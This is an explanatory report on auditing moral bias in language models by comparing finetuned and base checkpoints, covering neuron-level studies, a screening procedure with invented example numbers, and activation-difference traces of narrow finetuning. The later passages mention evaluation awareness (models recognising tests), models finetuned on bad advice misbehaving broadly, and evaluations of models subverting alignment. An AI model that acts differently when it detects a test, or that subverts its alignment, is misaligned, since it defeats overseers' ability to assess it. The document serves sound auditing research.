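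They suggest that developers could keep the biases that work well in practice, but admit that deciding what counts as working well requires a judgement that depends on the context. For example, a model that predicts how people will answer a survey should show the Knobe effect, but one that helps a court assess a defendant's intentions probably shouldn't, because the court has to consider the harm separately. Steering that an operator can switch on or off for each use makes more sense for a bias like this than a permanent change to the weights.

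## Auditing a finetuned model against its base model

Most audits of moral judgement examine only a model's answers. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, also recorded which neurons were active while the finetuned Llama processed 54 moral prompts. The recordings revealed things that the answers did not, but the researchers didn't run the base model, so they couldn't tell which stage of training had produced them.

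### Inside a finetuned Llama

The researchers used a tool from the research organisation Transluce that provides AI-written descriptions of this model's neurons. Of the 54 prompts, 17 were classic dilemmas, policy questions and questions about ethics itself, and 6 were role-playing scenarios. The other 31 were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Of these, 15 varied the means, such as pulling a lever or bribing a bystander, and 16 varied who the people were.

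The tool scores each neuron by dividing its activation by a value that the neuron exceeds only about once in 100,000 tokens. Dasdan and colleagues ranked the neurons by score and counted a neuron as ethical if its description contained a word like "moral", "harm" or "duty". They did not count 88 neurons whose descriptions used such a word in an unrelated sense.

In every group of prompts, about 5% of the neurons were ethical, but their positions in the ranking differed. The first ethical neuron typically came third in the trolley prompts and ninth in the others. Moral vocabulary in the prompt didn't guarantee a high position. When the researchers asked the model to rank five moral foundations by importance, the first ethical neuron came 78th.

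Many of the most active neurons had more to do with the setting than with the moral question. A neuron for "override" was among the most active when software could divert the trolley, and one for "junction" was when a laser sensor could divert it. The tool also groups active neurons with similar descriptions, and a story about cannibalism on a spaceship produced a group for cooking. Other groups are harder to explain, such as sports, which was among the ten largest groups for 8 of the 17 general prompts, including one about abortion law.

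An auditor who read only the answers would have seen none of this, but it is hard to interpret. The "junction" neuron may respond to railway vocabulary without affecting the verdict. A model may also need medical neurons to judge a medical dilemma well. Dasdan and colleagues accept both possibilities and don't conclude that ethics plays a small part in the model's judgements.

Ethical neurons also rank high in the trolley prompts largely because of a single neuron, described as responding to ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and saving people. It was in the top ten for all 31 trolley prompts. If it doesn't count as ethical, the first ethical neuron typically ranks sixth or seventh instead of third, and the share of ethical neurons in the top ten falls from about 20% to 10%.

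The model recommended diverting the trolley in 19 of the 31 versions and gave no clear recommendation in 11. In the remaining version, it recommended letting five wealthy people die to spare one homeless person, but when the five were homeless and the one was wealthy, it recommended diverting the trolley. This difference would be a moral bias if wealth is irrelevant to who should live, but with only one answer to each prompt, it could be chance.

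The neuron rankings can't settle this, because they came from separate runs in which the model wrote different answers. Even two prompts that differed only in spacing shared just six of their ten highest-ranked neurons, and the highest-ranked ethical neuron was fourth for one and second for the other. Small differences in rank between two versions of a dilemma therefore mean little.

We also don't know what activated the ethical neurons. The tool records each neuron's highest score over the prompt and the answer together, so an ethical neuron may be responding to the word "utilitarian" in the model's answer. Without prompts on other subjects for comparison, we can't tell whether 5% is high, because a question about cooking might produce the same share.

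Dasdan and colleagues describe their study as observational and propose a stricter standard for future audits, which they call mechanistic alignment. A model meets it if the features that carry morally relevant information cause its verdicts, even when incidental wording changes. Auditors would have to intervene on the activations to test this, and they would also need the base model to find out where a failure came from.

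### A screening procedure for two checkpoints

*Decoded but Unused* proposes a cheap screen for anyone who has both the finetuned model and its base model. An auditor could follow it in four steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in a feature that shouldn't affect the answer.
2. Give them to both models and measure how much the answers shift.
3. At each layer of both models, measure how closely the difference between the two kinds of prompt aligns with the difference between the two answers.
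4. Change the activations around the layers where the alignment appears, and check whether the answers change too.

The paper suggests also using the screen for other behaviours, such as refusing requests or deferring to the user. The example below shows how the screen could work for the Knobe effect in Llama-3.1-8B, with a few added checks and invented results.

For the first step, the auditor can use stories like the one about Bill and his gadget, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. *Decoded but Unused* warns that a benchmark made up of wrongdoers' own accounts would underestimate how much framing affects a model, because such accounts rarely persuaded the finetuned Gemma. The auditor should also include some easy cases, such as the thrown brick and the vase knocked over by accident.

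In the second step, the auditor asks whether Bill caused the side effect intentionally and records the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". The shift is the average for harmful stories minus the average for helpful ones. But harmful stories might make a model more likely to say "No" to any question, which would hide part of the bias. The auditor can correct for this by also asking whether Bill caused the side effect unintentionally. If the model treats the two words as opposites, the shifts are

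s₁ = v + j for "intentionally" and s₂ = v − j for "unintentionally",

where j is the shift in the judgement of intention and v is the shift towards "Yes" regardless of the question. It follows that j = (s₁ − s₂)/2.

Suppose the finetuned model gives s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −6. Then j is 4 and v is −2, so the first question alone would have shown only half of the bias. If the base model gives 0.3 and −0.1, its j is 0.2, which is evidence that the model is nearly unbiased only if its scores for the brick and the vase are far apart.

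The third step uses the alignment cosine, the similarity between the harmful-minus-helpful direction in the activations and the readout's direction from "No" to "Yes". The paper recommends looking for a peak at particular layers of the finetuned model and a flat curve in the base model. To estimate how high a peak could be by chance, the auditor can randomly swap the labels "harmful" and "helpful" within pairs, find the highest cosine over all layers, and repeat this many times, all without rerunning the model. In the example, the cosine in the late layers should also change sign when the question changes from "intentionally" to "unintentionally". If it doesn't, the peak reflects a preference for one of the answer words.

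The cosine is useful only for finding candidates. It predicted the size of the framing effect poorly across models, so the auditor should use the behavioural shift to judge how serious a bias is. According to the paper, the screen suits features that researchers already know to be present after pretraining. For other features, the auditor would also need to train a probe on the base model, since a flat curve doesn't show that the feature is missing.

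In the fourth step, the auditor patches activations between harmful and helpful stories in the finetuned model. The auditor should include layers well before the peak in the search, and use one set of stories to choose the layer and another to measure the effect. The auditor can then combine the lower layers of one model with the upper layers of the other to find out which layers finetuning had to change.

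All of this takes little computation. With 80 stories, two questions and two models, the second and third steps need 320 runs. Patching 40 pairs in both directions at each of Llama's 32 layers takes another 2,560 runs per question.

The table shows what the possible results would suggest about the source of a bias.

| Base model on easy cases | Bias in base model | Bias in finetuned model | Likely source |
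|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | Yes | Same size | Pretraining |
| Answers correctly | Yes | Larger | Pretraining, strengthened by finetuning |
| Answers correctly | Yes | None | Pretraining, with finetuning removing or hiding it |
| Answers correctly | None | Yes | Finetuning |
| Doesn't answer correctly | Can't tell | Yes | Can't tell |

The paper's example, moral framing in Gemma-3-4B, belongs in the last row until someone checks whether the base model can answer easy questions of the same kind. Prompting a model with solved examples or a sentence to complete might move it out of that row.

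When the bias appears only in the finetuned model, the combined models from the fourth step help show whether finetuning had to change the earlier layers or only the later ones. "Finetuning" in the fourth row needs some care because, in the cross-tuning experiments, a bias appeared only after finetuning but its direction depended on the base model. Comparing one matched pair can't reveal this dependence or separate the effects of supervised finetuning from those of preference optimisation.

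### Finding out what a model was finetuned on

The screen only works for a bias that the auditor has thought of. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried a more open-ended comparison. They ran a model before and after finetuning on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations,

δ = finetuned activation − original activation,

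at each of the first five tokens, using the middle layer. The text had nothing to do with the finetuning, so one might expect δ to contain little of interest.

To read δ, they inserted it into another prompt and checked which words became most likely. They also used it to steer the finetuned model while the model answered everyday requests. The most likely words included "Culinary" for a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, and "stocks" and "investments" for one finetuned on risky financial advice. When they steered the baking model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began a baking guide.

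The researchers tested 33 such models, each finetuned for a narrow purpose. They gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and let it send five prompts to each pair of models. They then asked it what the finetuning had been for. The agent identified at least the general purpose of 91% of the models. An agent without the activation differences did so for only 39%, even with up to fifty prompts.

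This may look like a promising way to discover moral biases, but it probably works because of the narrow training. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always leaning a little towards cakes. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues replaced only the part of the finetuned activation that lies along δ:

new activation = P × original activation + (I − P) × finetuned activation,

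where P keeps the part of a vector along δ and I − P keeps the rest. For example, if the part along δ is 1 in the original model and 5 in the finetuned one, it becomes 1 again and nothing else changes. This made the models worse at predicting their finetuning data. In the Qwen and Llama models it also made them better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if δ were a form of overfitting. The Gemma model didn't improve on ordinary text, perhaps because finetuning had changed its activations so much that any replacement disrupted it.

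Mixing ordinary web text into the finetuning data removed most of the trace. Adding 4,000 such texts to 40,000 finetuning examples weakened it considerably, and with 80,000 texts the steered answers were hardly closer to the finetuning data than unsteered ones. The extra text also made the models, especially the Llama model, learn the false facts less well.

A more worrying result for auditors comes from models finetuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which makes them misbehave on other subjects too. Mixing ordinary chat data into this training weakened the trace, but the models still misbehaved almost as much, so a weak trace is poor evidence that a model is harmless.

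### Why narrow test models mislead

Researchers often test an auditing method by finetuning a model to have a known flaw and checking whether the method finds it. For moral bias, they might finetune a model on 10,000 stories in which the narrator calls harmful side effects intentional. The model would probably become more likely to produce stories about side effects, whatever text it is given. A method could then pass the test by detecting that topic, without finding anything about how the model judges intentions.

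Ordinary chat finetuning covers thousands of topics, and a moral bias may come from a small part of the data or from a general habit such as caution. When Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of three Qwen and Llama models, they found no clear trace of the finetuning except seven Chinese phrases in one Qwen model, with meanings like "under the condition". These phrases may be unrelated to chat. Three models finetuned on food, medical or satellite images showed weak traces that sometimes still revealed the subject of the images.

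A method that succeeds on narrowly finetuned models may therefore fail on the assistants that people use, and results about layers may not carry over either. Even for the narrow models, the most informative layer depended on the method. Of the four depths the researchers compared, the last layer gave the most relevant words, while the middle layer was best for steering.

Olmo, with its published checkpoints, would make a better test case because its developer finetuned it broadly. Researchers could also continue a normal chat finetuning run with a few hundred biased examples mixed into the data, then reduce their number until an auditing method misses them.

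Comparing models on unrelated text is still useful in audits. Many companies finetune a finished chat model on their own, often narrow, material. Minder and colleagues found that their agent could identify this later training about as well when they compared the final model with the original base model as when they compared it with the chat model, even though the difference from the base model also included all of the chat finetuning. An auditor who has only the base model for comparison could therefore still find out that someone had finetuned the assistant on, say, one church's teachings about abortion.

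### Access to the base model

To compare activations in a finetuned model and its base model, or to change them, auditors need the weights of both models or a developer who will run the experiments for them. Meta, Google and Alibaba have published the base and finetuned checkpoints for many of their open models, which is why almost all the research on the source of moral bias uses Llama, Gemma or Qwen. Developers of closed models seldom release either, so outsiders can question the finished assistant but have no base model to compare it with.

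A developer could allow part of the comparison without sharing any weights. If auditors could send prompts to the base model and see the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", they could complete the first two steps of the screen, which are enough to choose a row in the table but not to identify the layers involved. The developer could also run the third and fourth steps on the auditors' prompts and report the results, but the auditors would then have to trust the developer.

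A company can also let auditors work inside it. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose tool Dasdan and colleagues used.

The published descriptions of two embedded evaluation pilots don't promise the access needed to compare a finetuned model with its base model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six staff to spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. They will assess models throughout training "with scoped rules of access", which may let them question several checkpoints but doesn't imply that they can examine a base model's activations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week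 review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. The review covers behaviours such as deception and manipulation, but neither pilot is about moral bias.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to give them access.

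Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for access before release on the grounds that testing only the final checkpoint is insufficient, partly because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally. This argument doesn't rest on moral bias, but auditors who can study a model during training can also more easily compare its checkpoints and find out when a bias appeared.

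Any audit of a model's behaviour is less reliable if the model recognises that it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Apollo Research lists it among the limitations of testing only the final checkpoint. A story about a gadget that kills babies, followed by a scale from 0 to 10, looks far more like a test than a user's question. Examining the activations doesn't solve the problem, because they come from the same prompts. If only the finetuned model recognises the test, an auditor may even mistake the resulting difference between the models for part of the bias.
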